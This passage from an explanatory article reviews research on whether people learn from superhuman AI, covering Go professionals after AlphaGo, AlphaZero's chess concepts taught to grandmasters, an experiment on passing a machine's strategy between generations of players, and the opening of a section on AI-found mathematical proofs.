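To calculate it, the researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point on the board. They then added a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. They linked groups or areas whose predictions shifted together, giving more weight to links between those close to each other. They summarised the resulting network in one number, its largest eigenvalue, which is high when many strong links connect.

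Since 2016, professionals have kept tension higher than professionals did from 2000 to 2015, and close to the level in Leela Zero's games. Among human players in general, tension falls as they get stronger, so greater skill alone would not explain the change. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI not to simplify positions too early.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo can explain at most part of the increase. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around 2008. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them, so something else probably started the rise. The peak in 2016 to 2019 is easier to attribute to AlphaGo and its successors.

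More complicated positions are also harder to play. In games that were still close, professionals since 2016 made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, where an error is a move that lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. Between moves 80 and 150, about 5% to 10% of their moves were errors, and the error rate approached 15% towards move 190. A mixed group of Go programs stayed near 2% throughout. Fatigue and time pressure may account for some of the human errors. Cerioli and colleagues give no comparable figures for professionals before 2016, so it is still unknown whether today's players handle these complicated middle games better than their predecessors would have.

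## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to four grandmasters

We can't tell from Go records where a professional picked up a particular idea, because players shared what they found. Schut and colleagues ran a more direct test in chess. They extracted ideas from inside AlphaZero, discarded those that seemed useless or already familiar, and had four grandmasters study examples of some of the remaining ones. The grandmasters then tried new positions without AlphaZero's help.

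All four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players and have held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues wanted players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human chess knowledge could learn something beyond it.

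### Finding an idea nobody has named

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that represents one idea the network uses. It is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the idea is present.

The search assumes that the network stores its ideas in a form that a simple linear model can detect. The evidence for this is fairly good, since McGrath and colleagues used such models to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero. The search would miss an idea stored in a more complicated form.

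To find the vector for a known idea, researchers can collect positions that contain it and positions that do not. Nobody can do that for an idea that has no name. Schut and colleagues instead compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected, since its tree search produces both. If AlphaZero had a reason for its choice, that reason should leave a trace in the activations along the chosen line. They looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

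minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for all *t* ≤ *T* and all *j* ≤ *J*

- *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line.
- *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that leaves the chosen one at step *j*.
- *T* is the length of the line, and *J* is the latest step at which a rejected line may branch off.
- The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products.
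- ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*, ignoring minus signs.

The constraints require the idea to score at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected lines. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the vector holds one idea and little else. Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations of 3, 1 and 5 in the chosen line and 3, 4 and 2 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 0 and 1 separate the two lines, 5 against 2, using only the third unit. (Read literally, the constraints also allow a vector of zeros, which has the smallest sum of all, so the computation needs some further condition to exclude it.)

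With only one rejected line, many vectors would fit, so Schut and colleagues added more rejected lines that branch off later. They stopped five steps before the end so that each line had enough steps left to develop. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

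The idea of contrasting pairs came from a wider line of research. Burns et al. used it in 2022 to find directions in a language model that correlate with truth, according to *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human games

Grandmasters already know most of the chess ideas AlphaZero uses, so the researchers had to narrow their search for new ones. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They then picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions chose different moves. These differences probably come from something the program learned late in training.

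To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues compared the lists of activations that positions from AlphaZero's games produce in the network with those from grandmasters' games. They measured the rank of each set, which is the smallest number of lists that can be scaled and added to produce all the others, and treated it as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions, more than any layer has units, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

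| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position as the network receives it | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last in the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, which helps to propose moves | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 of its network, and about 3% more in layer 23. The positions themselves are no more varied by this measure, so the difference arises inside the network. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, and they searched these two layers for chess ideas.

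The comparison is consistent with that reading but does not prove it. AlphaZero had trained only on its own games, so its network may simply represent positions like those in finer detail. An extra direction also does not necessarily correspond to a useful idea.

### Testing each idea on a student network

The search produced many vectors, and some described a quirk of a single position. Schut and colleagues kept an idea only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero.

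The researchers first collected prototypes, positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then looked for a student that could play chess but did not know the concept. For each concept, they chose the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

The student trained on some of the prototypes, chosen at random, by matching the teacher's move probabilities. Its training reduced this quantity:

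loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(*x*), π_student(*x*))

The sum runs over the training positions *x*, and π(*x*) is the list of probabilities that a network gives to the possible moves in *x*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's. It adds up, over all the moves, the teacher's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The total is zero when the lists agree and large when a move has a high probability in the teacher's list but a very low one in the student's. The researchers then counted how often the student and teacher chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen.

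Because any lesson from a stronger player might help, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. They improved much less. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the rule limiting how much the student could know at the start, so it is not the share of ideas that a student tried and failed to learn. A neural network can learn the remaining ideas from examples, but a person may find them much harder to learn.

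### Testing whether an idea is new

A teachable idea may still be one that every grandmaster knows. The novelty filter checks whether AlphaZero's games supply better building blocks for a concept vector than human games do. Rather as a painter might try to match a colour from two sets of paints, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions found in human games, then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. They compared the errors:

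novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ *u*ᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ *u*ᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

Here *u*ᵢ(human) and *u*ᵢ(AlphaZero) are basis vectors from the human games and AlphaZero's games. The numbers βᵢ and γᵢ set how much of each basis vector to use, and the researchers choose them to make each error as small as possible. Both sums use the same number of basis vectors, *k*, because the set with more would otherwise have an advantage. A positive score means that the basis vectors from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept's vector more accurately than those from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried.

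The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which may bias this comparison in their favour. The filter also measures only what appears in grandmasters' games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical test to asking experts, because a new idea can sound familiar once someone describes it in words.

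### The grandmasters' scores

The human study had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. That makes 36 to 48 puzzles per player, counting the first set twice.

The researchers gave the grandmasters no explanation in words and didn't tell them which puzzles belonged together. They used puzzles because chess coaches often teach with themed ones, and they left out written descriptions because those might introduce mistakes. Each grandmaster received different concepts because the researchers didn't know which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

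An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues gave the scores as percentages in 2023, and the 2025 version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

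The 2025 version lists the last score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. Together the four solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it, out of just over 50 each time, and nearly half of the gain came from one player.

Luck could produce some of these changes. If a player had a steady 40% chance of solving each puzzle, the difference between their scores on two sets of 12 would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 puzzles. The gains of one, two and three puzzles are within or close to that range. The first grandmaster's result is harder to attribute to luck. If the five puzzles this player could solve were spread at random among the 24, all five would land in the second set only about 2% of the time, although the best of four results is more likely to look impressive by chance.

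The combined result is stronger than most of the individual ones. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error measures how far chance might have moved the average, and theirs looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, a total gain of eleven puzzles spread over the concepts in this way gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure chance but is much weaker evidence than the published figure suggests.

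### A bishop that provokes a pawn

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four for a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square from which it helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn can chase it away.

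Black's pawn moves from h7 to h6 to attack the bishop, which retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it all along. Each side has used one extra move, and the only difference on the board is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That small difference matters a few moves later. In one of AlphaZero's lines, Black's king castles on that side of the board and the players exchange some pieces. Black then attacks White's queen, and White gives it up for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White has traded nine points for six. But White stands better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would leave White in a losing position.

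Strong players already know about queen sacrifices and know that provoking a weakness can help. Combining the two so early in the game, for a long-term advantage rather than an immediate win, seems to be new.

AlphaZero's activations group this puzzle with another that looks quite different. In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move and rearranges the other pieces, then in one line gives up a pawn that was helping to shelter White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan to push that pawn "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They tried to find out by building a graph linking AlphaZero's concept to ideas with human names, which connected it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links relate the concept to familiar ideas but would not tell a player when to use it.

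The grandmaster who solved two new puzzles may have learned a strategy rather than just answers, but nobody, including the researchers, has stated the principle behind it.

The five concepts on which scores did not rise are hard to interpret, because a single puzzle can turn a gain into a loss. Four examples may also be too few to teach some ideas. In another of the published positions, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook to press the attack. AlphaZero pulls the queen back to White's first row and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to regroup, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. A learner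 can see from the example that retreating was right here, but will find it much harder to see how this position differs from the many in which a player should keep attacking.

### Did they learn the concepts?

The grandmasters may have improved for reasons unrelated to the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player would know that the answers tend to be strange and might look longer at moves that break the usual rules. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and argue that top players should be harder to influence in this way because they look for hidden ideas all the time, but they accept that they cannot tell how much this effect mattered.

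A control group would help to separate the two explanations. Some grandmasters could study AlphaZero's play in random positions, then try the same final puzzles as everyone else. The researchers ran this comparison on the student networks but did not have enough grandmasters to run it on people. The networks' results make the general explanation more plausible, because student networks trained on one concept also got better at random positions.

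*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess experiment with such controls. Learners saw recommended moves with no explanation, an empty "placebic" explanation or a useful one, then took a test. The experiment covered forks and pins, which are basic tactics, so ordinary learners could take part. Schut and colleagues could not use ordinary learners because very few people are strong enough to learn ideas at the edge of human chess knowledge.

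If the players learned only to take strange moves seriously, AlphaZero would still have improved their unaided play. But they would have gained one broad habit rather than a set of new concepts, and they might have learned it just as well from a collection of AlphaZero's games, without anyone looking inside its network.

The final puzzles may also have been easier than the first ones. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, which removes any systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, the easier ones could still have ended up in one set by chance. With more players, half could have started with each set to balance out any difference in difficulty.

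*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* objects that the grandmasters may have already known the ideas. People often see an idea in a position and reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster could easily think of provoking the pawn and still fail to see that the queen sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. On this account, AlphaZero did better because it calculated better, not because it had a concept the grandmaster lacked.

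That explains the low scores in the first phase well, but it explains the later rise less well. Nobody gets much better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions. If the rise is real, the examples must have changed something, most likely which moves the players thought worth calculating. Chess ideas help players largely in this way.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good play. A grandmaster who chose a different move of equal strength would have scored nothing. The best move against perfect play may not be the most useful one against a person. Marc Barthelemy's *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that programs' evaluations often have little practical value for human players, because the advantage exists only if the player then finds a long series of exact moves. Someone who learned to play AlphaZero's bishop move but missed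 the queen sacrifice might do no better than someone who played the natural move.

The final puzzles came from the same study as the lessons, and nobody checked whether the grandmasters later used the ideas in their own games. The Go players' improvement was seen in their own games.

Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a "proof of concept", which seems fair. It makes it likely that top players can learn something from examples chosen by looking inside a superhuman program, but it does not establish that the four grandmasters learned 13 new concepts, or even eight. The researchers recommend a larger study that gives players more time and lets them try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

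### Extensions since the grandmaster study

AlphaZero's code and games are private, but the puzzles from the study are public, so another team could give them to new players with a control group. Researchers have put more effort into finding and explaining ideas than into testing whether people learn them. They often work with Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to Leela, to separate the ideas behind a plan and sort them into types.

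Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further by following how Leela's network combines such pieces of information to choose a move. They say one purpose of the work is to extract knowledge for people. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each extracted feature responded to the same thing. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual units, so people have a better chance of understanding the features.

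Lin and colleagues' main example shows that a network can contain mistaken ideas alongside good ones. White can give checkmate in one move, but the network, playing without search, gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another check 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern around one of White's pawns. A student who learned this idea from the network's internals would play worse. Schut and colleagues had some protection against this problem because they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network to decide which lines were better.

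A network's ideas may also depend on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues looked only at standard chess. It examines a different network, which plays standard chess at an Elo rating of about 2750, the level of a top grandmaster. The network falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. It learned differently from AlphaZero, so the result may not apply to AlphaZero. Chess960 would also be a good test for people, since a player who had grasped a principle should be able to use it from an unfamiliar starting position.

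The grandmasters had no explanations in words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to supply such explanations by asking language models why the chess program Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a motif, a short piece of code that returns true or false for any position, so that the researchers could test it on positions the model had not seen.

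The test catches explanations that only seem to work. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated positions that followed a good move from those that followed a worse one. But it was also true of very similar positions in which White had since lost the advantage, so it didn't explain why the move was good. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of new positions: those that keep the advantage, those that follow the worse move, and those that closely resemble the first group but in which the advantage has been lost.

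When Press and Golubev asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for explanations, its average score was 0.031 out of 1. They then had models build collections of motifs by trial and error on 200,000 positions, keeping those that were more often true of winning positions than of losing ones. Choosing explanations from its own collection raised Fable 5's score to 0.296, the highest of the eight models they tried. Most of the motifs still failed on at least one group much of the time.

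Many of the motifs are also ideas that players have known for generations, such as having more pieces or keeping both bishops. These are useful to a learner, but people and machines mostly share them already, whereas Schut and colleagues were looking for knowledge that only the machine has. A method that rewards motifs for holding across many thousands of positions may well favour common ideas over rare ones like the provocative bishop move.

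Fifteen titled players compared these explanations with the ones the models gave when simply asked. They preferred the new ones in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true preference could be close to even. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. The players said which explanation they found better but did not have to find a move afterwards, so the comparison did not test whether either kind of explanation would have helped them play.

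## An experiment on passing a machine's strategy from person to person

The four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's examples directly, and nobody checked whether they could teach others what they had learned. If a machine's students can't pass on its ideas, those ideas will disappear when the students stop playing. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people could preserve a machine's strategy after the machine was gone. They recruited 1,155 people online and had them learn from machines or from one another over five "generations". *Nature Communications* published the final version in August 2026.

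### A game that rewards early losses

Players moved through a network of 12 places joined by 30 links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and players had ten moves to collect as many points as possible. They could see only the links leading out of places they had already visited.

The network had four levels, which players were not told about. On the lowest level, a player could collect 200 points a move. The links worth 400 were all on the highest level, and getting there meant taking at least three losses of 50. In a typical network, the two strategies compare as follows:

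| Total points | After 3 moves | After 6 moves | After 7 moves | After 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all losses | 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Take three losses first | −150 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 2,650 |

A player who takes the losses is 750 points behind after three moves and doesn't get ahead until the seventh. Brinkmann and colleagues expected people to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid losses and prefer immediate gains.

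The machine players were small neural networks that learned by reinforcement learning. They saw no more of the network than a person did. During training, each one adjusted its estimate of a move's value towards this target:

target = points for the move + 0.99 × highest estimated value among the next moves

Once the machine has learned that the top level is valuable, the target raises its estimate of the value of taking the loss that leads there, then of taking the loss before that one. The machines first learned to avoid losses, as most people did, and found the better strategy only with more training. They could train for longer because they could play thousands of rounds in about five minutes, while a person practised on six networks.

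### Five generations of players

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations contained only people. In the other half, the first generation had five people and three machines, and all later generations were human.

Players in the first generation practised alone, then recorded their solutions to four networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, tried the network on their own and saw how their result compared. They then solved four more networks for the next generation to watch. These networks were new to them, so memorising a route would not have helped.

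Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to copy. People still used the strategy in the last generation of 9 of the 15 mixed populations. In the other six, someone learned it from the machines, but it later died out.

Keeping the strategy is a modest achievement by this definition. A population qualified if its best player in the last generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one skilled person out of eight was enough. The average scores, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models, give a better idea of how much everyone gained:

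| | First generation after the machines | Last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed populations | 1,887 | 1,815 |
| Human-only populations | 1,482 | 1,586 |

After four handovers, the mixed populations were still ahead, but their lead had shrunk from 405 points to 229. The experiment did not run long enough to show whether the rest of the machines' benefit would last.

Brinkmann and colleagues also traced who had learned from whom. Everyone in the last generation of the mixed populations had a chain of teachers leading back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so such a chain does not guarantee that the strategy survives.

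### Copying and understanding

Participants wrote down their approach before and after learning from another player. Nobody in the next generation saw these notes, so the strategy spread only through demonstrations. In the mixed populations, the share of learners who mentioned deliberately taking losses rose from 2.7% before they watched anyone to 39.8% afterwards. The share after learning was between about 30% and 50% in each generation, compared with 1.9% overall in the human-only populations.

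The people who described the strategy had found what the demonstrations had in common and put it into words, rather than just copying a list of moves. Many of the remaining 60% never learned the strategy, and some participants wrote that choosing a negative link made no sense. Others may have used the strategy without describing it. The notes can't show how many people were in each group.

Stating the strategy also doesn't prove that someone knew why it worked. The people who coded the notes looked for whether the writer deliberately accepted losses, with or without giving a reason. One participant explained that taking the losses early leaves seven moves for collecting 400 points each. Someone else could have written "take the losses first" and done equally well without having worked that out.

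A shorter version of the game would show whether someone had learned a principle, at least for this game, or only a strategy. With six moves, taking the losses gives 1,050 points and avoiding them gives 1,200. Someone who knows the reason for the rule can see that there is too little time to recover the losses, while someone who knows only the rule will take them anyway. Every network in the experiment allowed ten moves, so the results do not show how many people had learned the principle.

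A technique can survive for generations without anyone understanding it. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment in which 14 chains of five people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. The wheels improved along the chains, although the participants did not come to understand the physics. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people can keep succeeding with a copied technique while conditions stay the same, but may not know how to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change.

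### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that people will permanently adopt a machine's strategy only if it meets three conditions. It has to be hard for people to discover, or the machine adds nothing. It has to be learnable, so that people can pick it up and pass it on. And learners have to be able to recognise that it is better than their own strategy. The proposal adapts the idea that culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection, which several of the same researchers had applied to AI in *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023).

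A discovery can meet two of these conditions but fail the third. The chess endgame tables contain wins that no player had found, and their advantage is indisputable, but John Roycroft could learn only parts of the method. Brinkmann and colleagues see AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a similar case. Scientists use its predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from them.

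The experiment met all three conditions at once, so it shows that together they can be enough, but not that each is necessary. To vary the conditions, the researchers built a simulation with the same generations and group sizes. Its agents could use a random strategy, which earned 600 points on average, a short-sighted one, which earned 1,400, or the best one, which earned 2,200.

For the first condition, the researchers varied the chance of finding the best strategy in one exploratory attempt, from certainty down to one in a million. Machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to find it. They make the most difference when the strategy is neither easy nor nearly impossible to find. If people find it once in ten attempts, a first generation of eight people will usually find it without machines. If people find it once in 10,000 attempts, about 0.6% of human-only populations would find it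 in five generations under the simulation's settings, while the three machines would find it in about 60% of mixed populations before the first handover. If people find it once in a million attempts, three machines will nearly always miss it too.

For the second condition, the researchers varied how reliably a learner picked up the demonstrated strategy. For the third, they compared agents that copied the best scorer among five candidates with agents that copied at random. With random copying, the machines' benefit almost disappeared.

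If learners choose whom to copy at random, the strategy is likely to become rarer over the generations. Machines make up three-eighths of the first generation, so each learner has a 37.5% chance of watching one. If learners pick up a demonstrated strategy 80% of the time, each has a 30% chance of learning it from a machine. The expected share of people who know it then falls to 24%, 19% and 15% in the following generations, because some learners fail each time and nothing makes up for the loss. Even perfect copying would only hold the share at 37.5%.

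If the learners can choose the best of five candidates, a random list includes at least one machine 55 times out of 56, so about 79% of the first learners, or roughly six out of eight, pick up the strategy. Every list in the next generation then includes someone who knows it, and about 80% learn it again. A small population can still lose the strategy by chance, but choosing the best scorer makes up for most of the loss from imperfect copying.

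The simulation's agents always identified the top scorer and tried to copy it. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that people behave this way. In its experiment, which involved no machine, 3,450 participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible. Learners in ten populations could see the previous generation's scores when choosing whom to learn from, while learners in ten others could not.

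Two methods became common. Selection sort goes through all 15 possible pairs in a fixed sequence, which makes it easy to teach. In gnome sort, a person compares neighbouring images and uses each result to decide what to do next. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to describe and learn. Over 12 generations, gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten populations with visible scores, and selection sort dominated nine of the ten without them. About 65% of those who learned from a high performer did not become one, but visible scores led more people to the harder method, which made up for the many who failed to learn it.

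Choosing good examples to copy may matter less when people can work out improvements themselves. Infobae's *Funcionalidad vs. belleza* (2026) reports an experiment in which 600 people in the Czech Republic and Cameroon designed objects to roll down a ramp. Each generation's objects rolled faster than the last, whether or not the researchers discarded the slow designs. The researchers attribute the improvement to the participants' understanding of the problem. In the reward networks, by contrast, the best links were out of sight, so people had little to reason from until they saw someone reach them.

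### Why the machine's solutions disappeared in 2022

Levin Brinkmann and other researchers had run a similar experiment earlier, and the machine's contribution did not last. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes 1,600 chains of eight players, in which 177 people each took part many times. Each player watched the previous player's solution to a network, then had 15 seconds to enter eight moves through the same network. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm.

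This algorithm was not superhuman. The researchers gave it a bias opposite to that of people and tuned it to score about as well as they did. They modelled both kinds of player with the same formula:

value of a move = its points + (1 − pruning rate) × value of the best continuation

The pruning rate measures how much a player discounts what comes later. In a pilot study, the estimated rate for people was 0.20 after most moves but 0.45 after a large loss. The algorithm's rate was 0.50 after most moves and 0.05 after a large loss.

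Suppose one move loses 100 points and leads to a continuation worth 300, while another gains 20 and leads to a continuation worth 100. The first move is better, with a total of 200 points against 120. A person with the estimated rates values the first at −100 + 0.55 × 300 = 65 and the second at 20 + 0.80 × 100 = 100, so the person chooses the second. The algorithm assigns them values of 185 and 70, so it chooses the first.

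In networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected without the algorithm. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later people did not benefit. When solutions scored equally well, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from another person's. They did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, so distrust of machines was not the reason. They also copied less from human solutions that contained large losses.

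The researchers concluded that the algorithm's solutions were lost mainly because they involved large losses, which people were reluctant to take, so people copied them less faithfully. They also acknowledged a limitation: each player saw only one earlier solution, so once someone in a chain had dropped the algorithm's solution, the next person had no way to get it back. *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the team's follow-up experiment to test whether such solutions would last if people could choose among several earlier players and learn from one who had succeeded.

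But the team changed much more than that. The later populations had three machines instead of one, and the machines played far better than people. Learners also practised the demonstrated moves and compared their own results with the demonstrations. Most importantly, they saw the same approach work on four networks, so they could learn a strategy. In 2022 each person had seen one route, which solved a single network, and had to keep it or replace it within seconds. Thompson and colleagues' results make it likely that choice contributed to the difference, but comparing the two Brinkmann experiments cannot show how much.

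### How far the game resembles real expertise

Half of the participants in the later experiment finished in less than 14 minutes, and they only had to learn one rule, which was to take a loss whenever they saw one. The rule worked because the researchers had arranged the networks so that losses appeared only on links to a higher level, which made a loss a reliable sign of something better ahead. A Go player or an investor who followed the same rule would soon do badly, because the hard part of their work is telling a useful sacrifice from an ordinary mistake.

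The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to get the difficulty right. In the first version, people failed to repeat the strategy even after seeing it. With written instructions, 4 out of 10 managed it. A simpler version was easier to learn, but some people then found the strategy unaided, so the researchers hid the unexplored links. They later removed the roughly 9% of generated networks in which avoiding losses scored better. In the last pilot, 9 out of 20 people followed the strategy without error.

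Careful tuning is reasonable in an experiment meant to show that something can happen, but it means the result of 9 populations out of 15 is not an estimate of how often people will keep what machines discover. If the game had been slightly harder, it could have been that no population kept the machines' strategy, and people would have found the strategy without machines if the game had been slightly easier.

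The strategy was also not machine-unique knowledge in the full sense. The researchers knew it before any machine learned it, since they built the networks around it, and the idea of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is old. The strategy was new only to the participants, who had a few minutes to find it.

With more time alone, more people might have tried the losses, but Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this. Two other experiments had different results on whether extra time alone can make up for not learning from others. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), 570 people combined items to invent tools. Individuals who came back for four 25-minute sessions did better than chains of four people who had one session each. In Thompson and colleagues' sorting experiment, people who practised alone for 52 trials still did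 worse than those who could choose whom to learn from.

Other researchers have taught people machine-discovered strategies for more realistic decisions. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) found that a few step-by-step demonstrations improved people's choices in a flight-planning task. *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (2024) extended the approach to choosing between projects, and training again improved people's decisions. In both studies, an automated tutor taught each learner directly, and the learners did not have to teach anyone else. The experiments therefore leave open whether a more complicated strategy would survive being passed from person to person.

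Real experts also rarely learn from four silent demonstrations. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* criticises the wheel study on these grounds, contrasting a short task on a screen with the continuous teaching and practice needed to make a bow and hunt with it. The same criticism applies to the reward networks. An apprentice has years to learn, can ask questions and can return to a teacher after failing. With that kind of help, people might preserve strategies far harder than the one in this game, provided they can tell which teacher to follow. That is easy in the game because every player has a score, but much harder in work without scores.

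## Two AI proofs in mathematics: one rewritten by people, one too long to read

Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct by checking it, which gives them a better guide to what is worth learning than the scores in the reward-network game. But a correct proof may be too long or too unfamiliar for them to learn from.

Digestion means turning a machine's proof into one that people can follow, shorten and extend. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to value this work more and being first less, as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. He hopes each result will be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". People who want to learn from a machine's proof have to digest it, though not everyone agrees that understanding is the aim of mathematics. In 2026, people quickly digested one famous AI proof, but by early December they had barely begun on another.

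### Points one unit apart

A 3 × 3 grid of points with unit spacing contains 12 pairs that are exactly one unit apart, six horizontal and six vertical. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of such pairs that any arrangement of *n* points can contain.

A grid can have more unit distances if the unit is longer than the grid's spacing. In a 10 × 10 grid, 180 pairs of points are direct neighbours, but 288 pairs are a chess knight's move apart, at distance √5, because a knight's move can go in eight directions and a step to a neighbour in only four. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √5 turns those 288 distances into unit distances. In larger grids, longer steps can give even more pairs. For example, a step of length √65 can go in 16 directions, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

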